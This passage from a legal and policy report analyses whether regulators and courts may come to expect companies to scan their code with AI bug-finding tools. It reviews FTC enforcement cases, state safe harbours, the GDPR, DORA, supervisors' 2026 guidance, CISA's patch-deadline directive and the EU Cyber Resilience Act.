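However, an AI scanner that read only the code could have missed Nomad's flaw, which also depended on a stored entry. A simple test with an invalid message would probably have caught it. Nomad had made the faulty update in response to an audit. A company that rushes out hundreds of fixes for AI findings also risks introducing new flaws, and the FTC could fault it for poor testing however thoroughly it had searched for bugs.

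The proposed settlement, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, would require Nomad to return the recovered assets but not to pay a fine. Nomad would also have to set up a security programme with secure development and testing practices. It would need a way to pause any system that makes irreversible transfers, unless an executive swears that this is technically infeasible. An independent assessor with access to the code would review the programme after the first year and then every two years for ten years.

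One clause requires Nomad to evaluate and adjust its security in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling its risks, which could bring AI scanning into the programme. If an AI scanner found flaws more cheaply than Nomad's existing tests, the company would struggle to justify ignoring it. But the clause does not require Nomad to buy a particular tool, and it does not bind other companies.

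The FTC's two sitting commissioners accepted the proposed order for public comment in December 2025. Once such an order is final, each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744, according to the FTC's announcement.

### Warnings that companies did not act on

Illuminate Education makes software that schools use to record attendance, test results and health information. It paid an outside firm to assess its security every year. In January 2020 the firm gave it a "C", reported weak control of user accounts, weak credentials, outdated software and insecure settings, and recommended repairs. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.*, alleges that account controls and credentials were still weak when the firm looked again in February 2021.

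On 27 December 2021 an intruder got in with the credentials of an employee who had left in April 2018. The intruder went unnoticed until 8 January and took database backups containing the personal information of 10.1 million students. The FTC again alleged that readily available, fairly cheap measures would have helped, but this time it listed some, including encrypting the data and regularly reviewing who had access to it.

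In June 2026 the FTC finalised an order that requires Illuminate to run a security programme and delete data it does not need. The law firm Alston & Bird concludes from the case that "ignored warnings amplify liability". That is a fair reading, although the FTC listed many failures together and did not suggest that a warning was essential to its case.

A report from an AI scanner could serve as the same kind of evidence. But Illuminate's assessor had identified a few broad weaknesses that a company could be expected to fix within a year, while a first AI scan may produce hundreds of findings of uncertain severity. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that was working through the serious findings than against one that had not read the report.

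Promises to fix vulnerabilities also become harder to keep as bug finding improves. In 2020 Illuminate told schools in New York that it fixed in a timely manner any material vulnerabilities it identified. A company that makes this promise and then buys a better scanner will find more vulnerabilities that it has to fix on time, and it risks a deception claim if it falls behind.

GoDaddy hosts websites for about five million customers. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc. and GoDaddy.com, LLC* that the company's policy before 2020 was to install critical patches within 30 days, but that it had no central way to check whether its teams had done so. In autumn 2019 it was running 30,000 servers whose software no longer received security patches. Since 2015 it had run only one penetration test (an attempt by testers to break in) on each part of its shared hosting service, and these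 tests missed weaknesses that the FTC later criticised.

According to the complaint, more frequent tests are more likely to find problems because systems change and further testing can catch more issues. The same reasoning would support repeated AI scans. The FTC has since finalised an order requiring a security programme and independent reviews.

The agency can also warn companies before it brings a case. On 4 January 2022, less than a month after the Log4j flaw became public, it published a blog post reminding companies of their "duty to take reasonable steps to mitigate known software vulnerabilities" (Brookings, *Why the FTC is telling companies to patch Log4j vulnerabilities*). In the post, the FTC (2022) threatened to use its "full legal authority" against companies that failed to protect consumers' data from Log4j or similar known flaws. It cited Equifax, which had agreed to pay $700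 million to settle with federal agencies and the states.

A blog post does not create new law. This one also concerned a widely known flaw, so it is little help in judging a company that never searched for flaws in its own software. The FTC's earlier complaints are more helpful on that point.

### The failures in 47 cases

*“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, a report by Isabella Wright and Maia Hamin for DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, reviews the FTC's record. Wright and Hamin started with 306 privacy and security cases and kept 47, brought between 2002 and 2024, that involved a software vulnerability or an intrusion and relied only on Section 5. They then set aside three cases about specific false claims, such as one about end-to-end encryption, and categorized the failures the FTC alleged in the other 44.

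| Alleged failure | Complaints, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Storing data without encryption | 20 |
| Leaving commonly known kinds of vulnerability open | 17 |
| Poor control or monitoring of network access | 14 |
| Poor staff training | 12 |
| Too little testing or auditing | 11 |
| Keeping data longer than necessary | 10 |
| No process for handling outside vulnerability reports | 5 |
| Installing patches late or not at all | 5 |
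| No multifactor authentication | 3 |

The counts reflect which failures the FTC chooses to pursue, not how common each one is. They are also slightly rough, since the note supporting the figure of 17 lists only 14 complaints. Nine complaints mentioned SQL injection, the flaw in the clinic's search box.

The FTC has often used the price and availability of a fix to show that a company's security was unreasonable. In its 2014 complaint against TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras, it noted that free software for securing stored login details had been available since 2008. It has also pointed to expert warnings and earlier attacks. In its 2003 case against the clothing company Guess, it noted that experts had been warning since 1997 about the kind of website attack at issue, and that reports of successful attacks had begun in 2000.

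The TRENDnet complaint is the closest precedent for AI bug finding. The FTC faulted the company for not testing its software with "invalid, unanticipated, or random data", which is the basic idea of fuzzing. It also faulted TRENDnet and two other companies for not reviewing their code. For more than a decade, therefore, the agency has expected some vendors to search for unknown flaws, and an AI scan would be a new way to do that.

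However, the FTC tends to adopt such methods late. The Guess complaint came about six years after the first expert warnings, and the TRENDnet complaint came about six years after the release of the free software. Multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, first appeared in this group of complaints only in 2022. By comparison, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 only since August 2026.

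The FTC can also lower its expectations. In four complaints between 2008 and 2011, it criticised companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. In 2016 it questioned the practice in a post, because research suggested that it did not improve security, and no later complaint in the study mentions it. If AI scanners wasted more engineering time than they saved, the FTC could lose interest in them too.

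### What the FTC can order

Nearly all of these cases ended in settlements called consent orders. The company usually neither admits nor denies the allegations, and no court decides whether its security was unreasonable. Other companies study the complaints closely, and some scholars call them a "common law" of data security, but judges in later cases do not have to follow them.

The most important court rulings came from cases in which two companies challenged the FTC. One was the hotel group Wyndham, which hackers had broken into three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies what Section 5 required. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the statute itself gave companies notice to expect a comparison of costs and benefits, and that Wyndham should have seen the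 problem at least after the second attack. Under that reasoning, the FTC would not have to publish a rule about AI scanners before faulting a company for not using them.

LabMD, a medical testing company, had more success against the FTC. An employee had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file with information on 9,300 patients. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because the agency had not shown that the exposure caused or was likely to cause injury, but the commissioners reversed that decision. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the resulting order because it required a new security programme that met "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", without prohibiting any specific practice. The court did not decide whether exposing private data is by itself enough injury for the FTC to act.

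That unsettled issue matters if an AI scan shows that strangers could have accessed customers' records for years but nobody can prove that any did. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had also made false claims about its security.

Since LabMD, the FTC has written more detailed orders. Of the 14 later orders in the Atlantic Council study, 12 required penetration testing and three required code review. The FTC could also require AI scanning, but it would be unwise to name a model because the order would long outlast it. Orders usually run for twenty years, and even the shorter Nomad and Illuminate orders run for ten, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*.

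The FTC has limited means of punishing a first offence. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of obtaining money for consumers in such cases, and the alternatives are slow. The responsible division has a few dozen staff, and the agency has brought only a few cybersecurity cases a year. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Privacy + Security Academy, 2026) reports that the agency's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes privacy and data security a separate enforcement priority, but a typical vendor still faces little risk of an FTC case.

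### State enforcement and California's private claim

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection statutes that resemble Section 5, as well as their states' data security laws, and they can often obtain money where the FTC cannot. In November 2025, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York settled with Illuminate for $5.1 million over the breach that led to the FTC's order.

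California also lets consumers sue under its Consumer Privacy Act. Statutory damages are $107 to $799 per consumer per incident, up from $100 to $750 before an inflation adjustment in January 2025, and a consumer whose actual loss is greater can claim that instead. Plaintiffs in federal court must still show a concrete injury.

A court choosing a figure within the range considers how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. A flaw that the business knew about but did not fix can help to show that its security was unreasonable, and can also support a higher award if the business left it open for months.

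The California claim applies to the business that held the data, so it is a poor fit for a vendor that only supplied the software. It also covers mainly larger businesses. Because it largely excludes medical records, which other statutes protect, the clinic's patients would probably have to sue under a different law. For a retailer that buys its software, the dispute would be about how fast it installed patches and how well it contained the intruder. If the retailer wrote its own checkout page, a plaintiff could also ask why it had not scanned the code.

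In *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity and Privacy Regulation*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues apply Skadden's prediction about AI tools to the California claim. They say plaintiffs could cite a failure to adapt to AI-enabled threats as direct evidence of unreasonable security. The prediction is plausible because the Consumer Privacy Act does not define reasonable security. But a business could adapt to faster attackers without running an AI scanner, by patching sooner or encrypting its data.

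### Safe harbours in Ohio and Texas

Some states give legal protection to companies that follow a recognised security framework. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that hold personal information a defence to tort claims over data breaches. To qualify, a business must have and follow a written security programme that reasonably conforms to one of several named frameworks, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards institute.

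The Texas law, in force since September 2025, is narrower. It protects only businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and only from exemplary damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant. To qualify, a business with fewer than 20 employees needs little more than sensible password rules and staff training, while one with at least 100 must follow a recognised framework.

Ohio's law could slow a rise in the standard of care, as Dempsey's proposed safe harbour could. NIST published its framework in 2014 and did not release version 2.0 until 2024. The framework calls for organisations to identify and record vulnerabilities but lets them choose the method. An Ohio business could argue that ordinary scanning satisfies the framework, even if most of its competitors use AI. When a framework does change, Ohio gives businesses a year to conform to the new version.

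Ohio's statute answers that argument, however, by requiring the scale of a company's security programme to reflect, among other things, "the cost and availability of tools to improve information security and reduce vulnerabilities". A plaintiff could argue that a large company which ignored a cheap and effective AI scanner had too modest a programme to qualify for the defence. How much the law slows the rise in the standard of care will depend on whether judges give weight to that factor or treat conformity with the framework as enough.

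NIST could also update the practices expected under the frameworks. Covington's *Eight Key Considerations for Lawyers Addressing Cyber Risks Posed by Frontier AI* (2026) notes that NIST has drafted a companion document whose topics include using AI to strengthen defences. Both companies and plaintiffs could cite the document as a guide to good practice.

Texas's law should have less effect on the standard, because a victim can still claim ordinary damages from a careless business. Neither state's safe harbour protects a company from the FTC.

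### No case yet over a missing AI scan

Neither the FTC nor any state appears to have faulted a company for failing to search its code with AI, but law firms are preparing clients for the possibility. In June 2026, Covington cited no enforcement action of this kind but advised companies to consider whether they could patch many AI-discovered flaws in quick succession, and whether they could defend how they decide which to fix first.

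The lack of an FTC case over AI scanning is weak evidence that the agency considers it optional, because FTC investigations take years. Hackers emptied Nomad's cryptocurrency bridge in August 2022, and the FTC announced its complaint in December 2025. The FTC took almost four years to reach the same stage after Illuminate's breach. At that pace, a complaint about a breach in late 2026 would appear around 2030, and the FTC could then consider which tools were cheap and available when the breach happened.

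A company's own advertising could lead to an earlier case. The statements that the FTC cited against Nomad included "We strive to take advantage of every tool that protects users." If a vendor publishes a sentence like that in 2026 and has never tried an AI scanner, the FTC has a deception claim that does not depend on whether reasonable vendors use AI scanners.

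## What supervisors expect of organisations that run software

A bank's supervisor can ask today, before anything has gone wrong, how quickly the bank patches its systems, whereas an FTC complaint about a breach in late 2026 might not appear until 2030. The supervisor can also expect the bank to patch faster next year, particularly in Europe, where many security duties are defined by flexible terms such as "appropriate".

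### "State of the art" under the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations that process personal data to secure it to a level "appropriate to the risk". They must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the kind of processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. They also need a process for regularly testing their security. The UK kept this rule after it left the EU.

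Most of these factors match terms in Hand's formula, but "state of the art" does not. German lawyers used the phrase long before the GDPR, and they place it between the methods that practitioners generally accept and the most advanced ones known to science. On that reading, a tool can be state of the art once it is on sale and has worked in practice, even if most companies have not adopted it. There is a good argument that AI scanners for source code meet that description. But cost and risk also count, so a small organisation can argue that a state-of-the-art tool would be out of proportion to the data it holds.

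An organisation sued under the GDPR also has to prove that its security was appropriate. In 2019 hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and some of those people sued. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a theft by outsiders does not by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data bears the burden of proof. In an American negligence case, by contrast, the patient would have to show that the clinic was careless.

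Recent penalties in the UK have been for more basic failings than not using AI to find bugs. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced Computer Software Group, which supplied software and hosting to the National Health Service, £3.07 million. In 2022 hackers had entered through a customer account without multifactor authentication and taken data on 79,404 people, including instructions for getting into the homes of 890 people who received care there. The regulator also criticised Advanced for poor patching and incomplete vulnerability scanning.

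Advanced was liable because it processed the data on its customers' behalf. The clinic's vendor would be in the same position if it hosted the appointment system. If it only supplied the software, Article 32 would apply to the clinic but not the vendor.

In October 2025 the regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. Capita had run penetration tests on systems holding millions of records only when it first put those systems into service. Its business units did not share the results with each other, so a weakness found by one unit could remain elsewhere in the company. An AI scanner would not have made the units share their results, and might have made the problem worse by producing more reports that went unshared.

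### Vulnerability duties in NIS2 and DORA

The NIS2 directive requires the organisations it covers, such as hospitals and energy companies, to manage their cyber risks, taking into account the state of the art and cost. Article 21 mentions vulnerability handling. Sistany describes this as a process obligation, meaning that an organisation must have and follow a procedure but does not have to fix any particular flaw by a particular date. A small clinic would usually fall outside the directive.

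DORA is more prescriptive. The detailed rules under it require financial firms to run automated vulnerability scans at least weekly on systems that support their critical or important functions. These scans mostly check for known flaws, which is much easier to automate than searching for new ones.

DORA also lists source code review among the tests that firms should use "where feasible", and cheap AI bug finding could change what that phrase requires. In 2024, a bank with ten million lines of its own code could reasonably have said that it did not have enough engineers to review them all. That argument is weaker in December 2026, although nobody has amended the regulation. The bank can still reasonably say that source code review is not feasible for software it licenses without the source code.

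### What financial supervisors asked for in 2026

Within four months of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, financial authorities in the UK, New York and the EU had written to the firms they supervise. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May. New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) sent two letters on 21 May. *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, summarises them.

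Buch, chair of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of the euro area's largest banks on 7 July in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). The EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, known together as the ESAs, followed on 31 July with *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026).

The verbs differ according to whether the authorities were writing about repairs or about AI tools:

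| Authority | Fixing flaws | Using AI for defence | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK authorities | Firms "should be able to" fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale" | Firms "should consider adopting" AI-enabled defences | "not intended to introduce new expectations" |
| NYDFS | Recommends that firms find ways to shorten repair times | Not among its four main groups of recommendations | "does not establish new legal requirements" |
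| European Central Bank | Calls on banks to "accelerate vulnerability and patch management at scale" | Calls for better "AI-enabled defensive capabilities", but AI-based scanning only "where appropriate" | Relies on existing duties under DORA |
| ESAs | "encourage" firms to "act fast and proactively" | Offer AI-driven vulnerability management as one example, depending on a firm's risk | Examples do not "establish additional requirements" |

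All four supervisors expect faster repairs, but none tells every firm to search its code with AI. The European Central Bank comes closest. Buch put AI-enabled defence among the short-term priorities, but her letter says a bank should first thoroughly assess an AI scanning tool's benefits and risks, then keep it under human oversight. New York's recommendations mention AI mainly as a help to attackers and as a source of new code that people should check before use.

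Buch's letter also has the most practical force. It told banks to submit an action plan by 31 October 2026, with resources, responsibilities and timelines, and said that supervisors would monitor their progress. A bank that promises in its plan to halve its patching time gives its supervisor a specific standard to hold it to.

Asking for faster repairs carries risks. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, explains in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that if too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank may have to either stay exposed or test the patches less and risk an outage like CrowdStrike's.

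Buch freed some time for the extra work by postponing the banks' annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. She also offered to consider adjusting other supervisory work, including repairs that supervisors had recommended in less urgent areas.

### How guidance without legal force becomes evidence

Because of the disclaimers, an authority cannot penalise a firm simply for departing from the guidance, but it can use the guidance to interpret a rule that does bind the firm. New York's cybersecurity regulation, for example, requires firms to fix vulnerabilities in a timely way, giving priority to the riskiest. An examiner deciding whether 40 days was timely could use the department's letters of 21 May as good evidence of what it was telling firms to do about their deadlines.

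Davis Wright Tremaine expects the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) to ask firms, in both examinations and enforcement actions, how they weighed its recommendations. Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026), in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI*, also expect closer scrutiny, and point to the department's record of pursuing firms that fall behind. The prediction is reasonable, because a supervisor that has sent a warning will want to know what its recipients did about it, though law firms do have an interest in making such letters sound urgent.

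A plaintiff suing for negligence could use the same documents to help prove that the bank knew AI could speed up attacks. The documents would also be some evidence of the precautions that informed people thought sensible at the time. American courts commonly let juries weigh advisory guidance in this way, and the bank could point to the disclaimer in response.

The word "consider" in the guidance helps both banks and supervisors. A bank that tried an AI scanner and recorded poor results has considered the tool, while a bank with no record of its decision will find it harder to claim that it made one. For now, the guidance makes it risky to ignore AI scanning, but not to reject it for good reasons.

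The supervisors' guidance helps claimants much less in a case against a business outside finance. A clinic's patients, for example, could cite it to show that the danger was widely known, but supervisors wrote it for firms with security departments and other resources that a clinic does not have.

### What firms told the FCA

After its May statement, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms how they were using and preparing for the new models. It published the answers on 2 September in *Frontier AI cyber resilience*. Firms reported that AI was finding vulnerabilities faster than they could respond. Without specialist tools, good validation and knowledge of the firm's own systems, the models produced many findings that were technically possible but hard to confirm, rank or act on. Several firms saw limited benefit in automatic discovery when the rest of the process could not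 keep up.

Even after experts rejected a substantial proportion of the AI's findings, the real vulnerabilities that remained could put considerable pressure on the people who write, test and install fixes. Some firms had therefore started with small, targeted uses of AI to learn where work would pile up before expanding its use.

Firms also found it harder to decide what to fix first, because a model can combine several flaws that each look minor into one serious attack. For example, one flaw in the clinic's system might reveal staff usernames and another might allow unlimited password guesses. A scanner might rate both as low severity, but together they could let a stranger log in. Several firms were therefore giving less weight to individual severity ratings and more to the damage an attacker could do by combining flaws.

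The review gives no figures and names no firms, so it cannot show how common these problems are or how much any firm spent. In a dispute about reasonable care, a plaintiff can still cite it as evidence that some financial firms were already using AI to search for bugs by September 2026, and a defendant can use it to argue that buying a model was the easy part and that a firm without enough engineers might have gained little from one.

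The FCA's review listed questions for firms to consider, though it introduced no new rules or expectations. The questions included whether a firm could tell technically plausible findings from "genuinely exploitable" ones, and where its bottlenecks in checking, repairing and testing were likely to be. The law firm Linklaters reads the UK and EU publications as a preview of what supervisors will ask. If so, a bank that can report only how many flaws its scanner found will be poorly prepared.

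### The June executive order and CISA's directive

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, citing concern that it might hinder AI development. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a draft obtained by the press would have created a clearinghouse where the government and AI companies could work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities. It would also have let AI developers give the government access to advanced models up to 90 days before release. Both schemes were voluntary, and neither would have required an ordinary company to scan its code.

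Trump signed the order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June. Eight days later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive that CISA said reflected the order's priorities. Federal civilian agencies must obey the directive. It does not bind private companies, though it tells agencies to review their contracts with suppliers.

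An agency has to answer four questions about each known vulnerability:

1. Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
2. Is the vulnerability in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited?
3. Can an attacker automate the whole attack, from finding a target to breaking in?
4. Would the attack give total control of the software, or only partial control?

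CISA publishes answers to the last three for every flaw in the CVE register, so the agency has to work out only whether its own system is exposed. For the fourth question, an attack that reveals all the information on a system also counts as total. The answers then determine the deadline, as set out in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to applying the directive:

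| Publicly exposed? | Attack can be automated? | Control gained | Deadline if in the catalogue | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 60 days |
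| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

In a forensic check, the agency investigates whether an intruder has already used the flaw. Taking a system off the internet may extend the agency's deadline, and a new entry in the catalogue may shorten it.

The flaw in the clinic's search box would be among the most urgent because anyone on the internet can reach it, an attacker can automate the attack, and a successful attack reveals every record. A federal agency would have three days to fix it even if nobody had yet been caught exploiting it, so the clinic's 19 days would be far too long by that standard.

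### What starts the three-day clock

Deadlines are counted in calendar days from when CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue or when the agency itself finds the flaw on a system and records it on its monitoring dashboard, whichever happens first. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls the deadlines unusually aggressive and shorter than those of most companies with mature security programmes.

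Dawson points out in *Three days to remediate* that the deadline for fixing a vulnerability does not run from the release of a patch. An agency could therefore run out of time before the vendor has produced one. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) criticises CISA for not addressing vulnerabilities that have no patch, though agencies can ask CISA for help with special cases.

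Sistany considers the second trigger the most consequential detail, because an agency that finds a flaw itself must then fix it by a certain date. Such a rule would normally tempt an organisation to stop looking. CISA can limit that temptation because it already receives agencies' scanning results automatically through the dashboard and would notice if an agency looked less. No authority has a comparable view of what a private vendor finds in its own code.

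### Faster for some flaws, slower for others

Under CISA's directive, which replaces two older ones, agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Under the first of the older directives, they had 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. Under the second, they had two weeks to fix most newer flaws in the catalogue, whatever the system.

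CISA has also relaxed some demands. An exposed flaw that is not in the catalogue, is hard to automate and gives an attacker only partial control now gets 60 days, even if its severity score would previously have given it 30. Flaws in the bottom tier have no fixed deadline, and an agency can leave them until the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which might be years away. The older directives set no deadline for most such flaws either, but CISA now explicitly permits the delay.

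This could free a lot of staff time. CISA analysed one large agency and found that 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, so it makes sense to concentrate on the worst.

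Sistany accepts the need for priorities but objects to how CISA sets them. A deep design flaw on an internal system can go to the bottom of the list even if it could give total control to an intruder who broke in through a different flaw. Attackers can also read the criteria and infer where agencies are likely to have left serious flaws unfixed.

AI may shrink the bottom tier, because a flaw qualifies for it only if attackers cannot reliably automate the attack. As models get better at writing exploits, CISA will have to classify more attacks as automatable. An internal flaw that could have waited for an upgrade would then have to be fixed within 60 days, and the deadline for some exposed flaws would drop from 14 days to three. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, said on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies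 could meet them. The new deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how agencies cope.

CISA encourages private organisations to adopt similar policies. Wiley's lawyers describe the timelines as "bordering on unrealistic" and warn that people may misread them as a schedule for everyone. A plaintiff will certainly be tempted to quote the three-day timeline. Comparing a defendant's response with it would be fair to a large company that left a well-known, easily exploited flaw on a public website for two months, but much less fair to a clinic waiting for its vendor to test a patch.

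A defendant can use the directive too. A company that postponed repairs to an internal system because the flaw was hard to exploit can argue that the federal government allows its own agencies to do the same. That argument works best if the company has followed the rest of the table. It does not help a vendor accused of failing to search its own code, because CISA's deadlines apply to flaws that someone has already found.

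## The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts duties on companies that make software, whereas CISA's deadlines bind agencies that run it. From December 2027, the Act will forbid these companies to release products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vendor can break that rule before anyone has attacked its product. AI bug finding affects what a vendor knows and may also affect whether the vendor has met a separate duty to test its products effectively.

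### Products inside and outside the Act

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software whose expected use includes a connection to another device or a network. It applies to companies that supply such products commercially in the EU, wherever they are based. Importers and distributors have some duties, but the manufacturer, which for software is the vendor, has most of them.

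Whether the Act covers software depends mainly on where the software runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July, explains that an app installed on a user's phone is a product, while a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports another product's functions. The Act applies if the clinic's vendor sells its appointment system for installation on the clinic's own server. It generally doesn't apply if the vendor hosts the system and receptionists log in through a browser, though NIS2 covers larger cloud providers. The clinic has no duties under the Act in either case.

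Leaving hosted software outside the Act is odd, because a vendor that hosts its software can install its own patches and is better placed to prevent a breach. The Act also excludes cars and medical devices, including insulin pumps whose failure could injure a patient, because they have their own EU rules.

### Dates and fines

Vendors have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027, and the July guidance left both dates unchanged.

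If a vendor first offers a version of its software in the EU before 11 December 2027, only the Act's reporting duty applies to that version unless the vendor later modifies it substantially. Even then, only the modified part has to meet the Act's other requirements, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026). Much of the code in which a first AI scan would find the most flaws will therefore be exempt from those requirements for years.

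The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for a vendor with turnover below €600 million, and €50 million for one with turnover of €2 billion. National authorities must consider a company's size when setting the fine. They can also order the company to withdraw or recall a product, which may cost it more than the fine.

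### What each duty depends on

| Duty | What it depends on | How AI bug finding could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the product's cybersecurity risks | The vendor's process, and whether the product is secure enough for those risks | Attackers with AI increase the risks |
| Release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities | What the vendor knows, or could look up in public databases | A scan before release adds to what the vendor knows |
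| Test and review security effectively and regularly | The vendor's process, and arguably what better tests could have found | Older tests may no longer be effective |
| Fix vulnerabilities without delay | What the vendor knows | Scans give the vendor more to fix |
| Exercise due diligence on other people's components | The vendor's process | Scanning a component is one way to check it |
| Handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period | How long people are likely to use the product | New tools find more flaws in old releases |
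| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities | What the vendor knows about attacks | Finding a flaw does not by itself require a report |

The risk assessment limits a vendor's freedom to decide how much security is enough. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the vendor must measure risk against the Act's requirements, not its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If no available measure reduces a risk enough, the vendor may have to change the product's design or intended purpose. The vendor must also keep the assessment up to date, so it may have to reassess a product whose code has not changed if an AI model makes exploits easier to write.

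The support period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A vendor that releases a product in 2028 may have to fix flaws that scanners find in it in 2032, usually at no charge to the customer. The vendor can limit the fixes to the latest version if customers can upgrade to it without extra cost. The period is no shorter for a vendor that tested its product well or didn't know about a flaw.

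The Act requires vendors to fix flaws "without delay" but, unlike CISA's directive, sets no fixed number of days. According to the Commission's published answers to common questions, as reported in Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling*, vendors do not have to patch every vulnerability but must assess the risk each one poses. This is an important concession for a vendor with hundreds of AI findings.

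### What "known" means

The Act defines "exploitable vulnerability" but not "known". The word could cover flaws the vendor has found, flaws anyone can look up, or flaws that ordinary tools would find.

*Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a European Commission draft from March, accepts the first two meanings. It treats a flaw as known once it appears in a prominent public database, such as the EU's own or the CVE register. A flaw may also be known because a researcher has told the vendor about it privately, the vendor's own tests have found it, or reliable media have reported it prominently.

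The rule about databases applies a limited form of constructive knowledge. A vendor that never checks the CVE register cannot claim ignorance of the flaws listed there. But under the draft, an unpublished flaw does not count as known merely because an AI scan would have found it.

The Act's wording supports that narrower reading. Article 13 requires a vendor that knows or has "reason to believe" that its product does not comply to correct it. The legislators could have used similar words in the rule about releasing products, but wrote only "known". They also created a separate duty to test, which would add much less if vendors already counted as knowing whatever a good test would reveal.

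Hans de Vries, the chief cybersecurity and operational officer of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took a stricter line at a conference in May, saying that AI scanners leave companies no reason to say they did not know about a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026) quotes him predicting lawsuits against companies that "should have seen the problem in the first place". His argument is stronger on the duty to test than on the meaning of "known". ENISA does not enforce the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

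It is also unclear exactly when a scanner's finding counts as knowledge. Under the draft, a vendor has a limited time to confirm that a reported flaw is real and affects its product, but should investigate promptly. A vendor that receives 900 unconfirmed findings the day before a release does not yet know of 900 vulnerabilities, but if it left them unread for a year, it would struggle to claim that it was still confirming them.

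### When a known flaw is exploitable

A flaw is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The draft guidance excludes flaws that someone can exploit only in a laboratory or a simulation. Whether a flaw is exploitable also depends on existing protections, according to Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, so it may fall outside the rule if another part of the product reliably blocks the attack.

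AI could change this part of the test even if "known" keeps its narrow meaning. Newer models are much better at writing exploits, so a flaw that a vendor recorded in 2025 and rightly dismissed as theoretical might be exploitable by 2027.

Sistany describes a similar problem with Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. Evaluators can certify a product with known, unfixed flaws if exploiting them would take more skill and time than the certified level assumes an attacker has. They revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier. Vendors could make the same mistake under the Act by treating an old judgement about exploitability as permanent.

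Suppose the clinic's vendor releases a new product in January 2028 with the ten known, unfixed flaws from the earlier example. The vendor has blocked the known attacks on two of them, so those two may not be exploitable. If five others can be exploited only in a laboratory, the rule applies to the remaining three.

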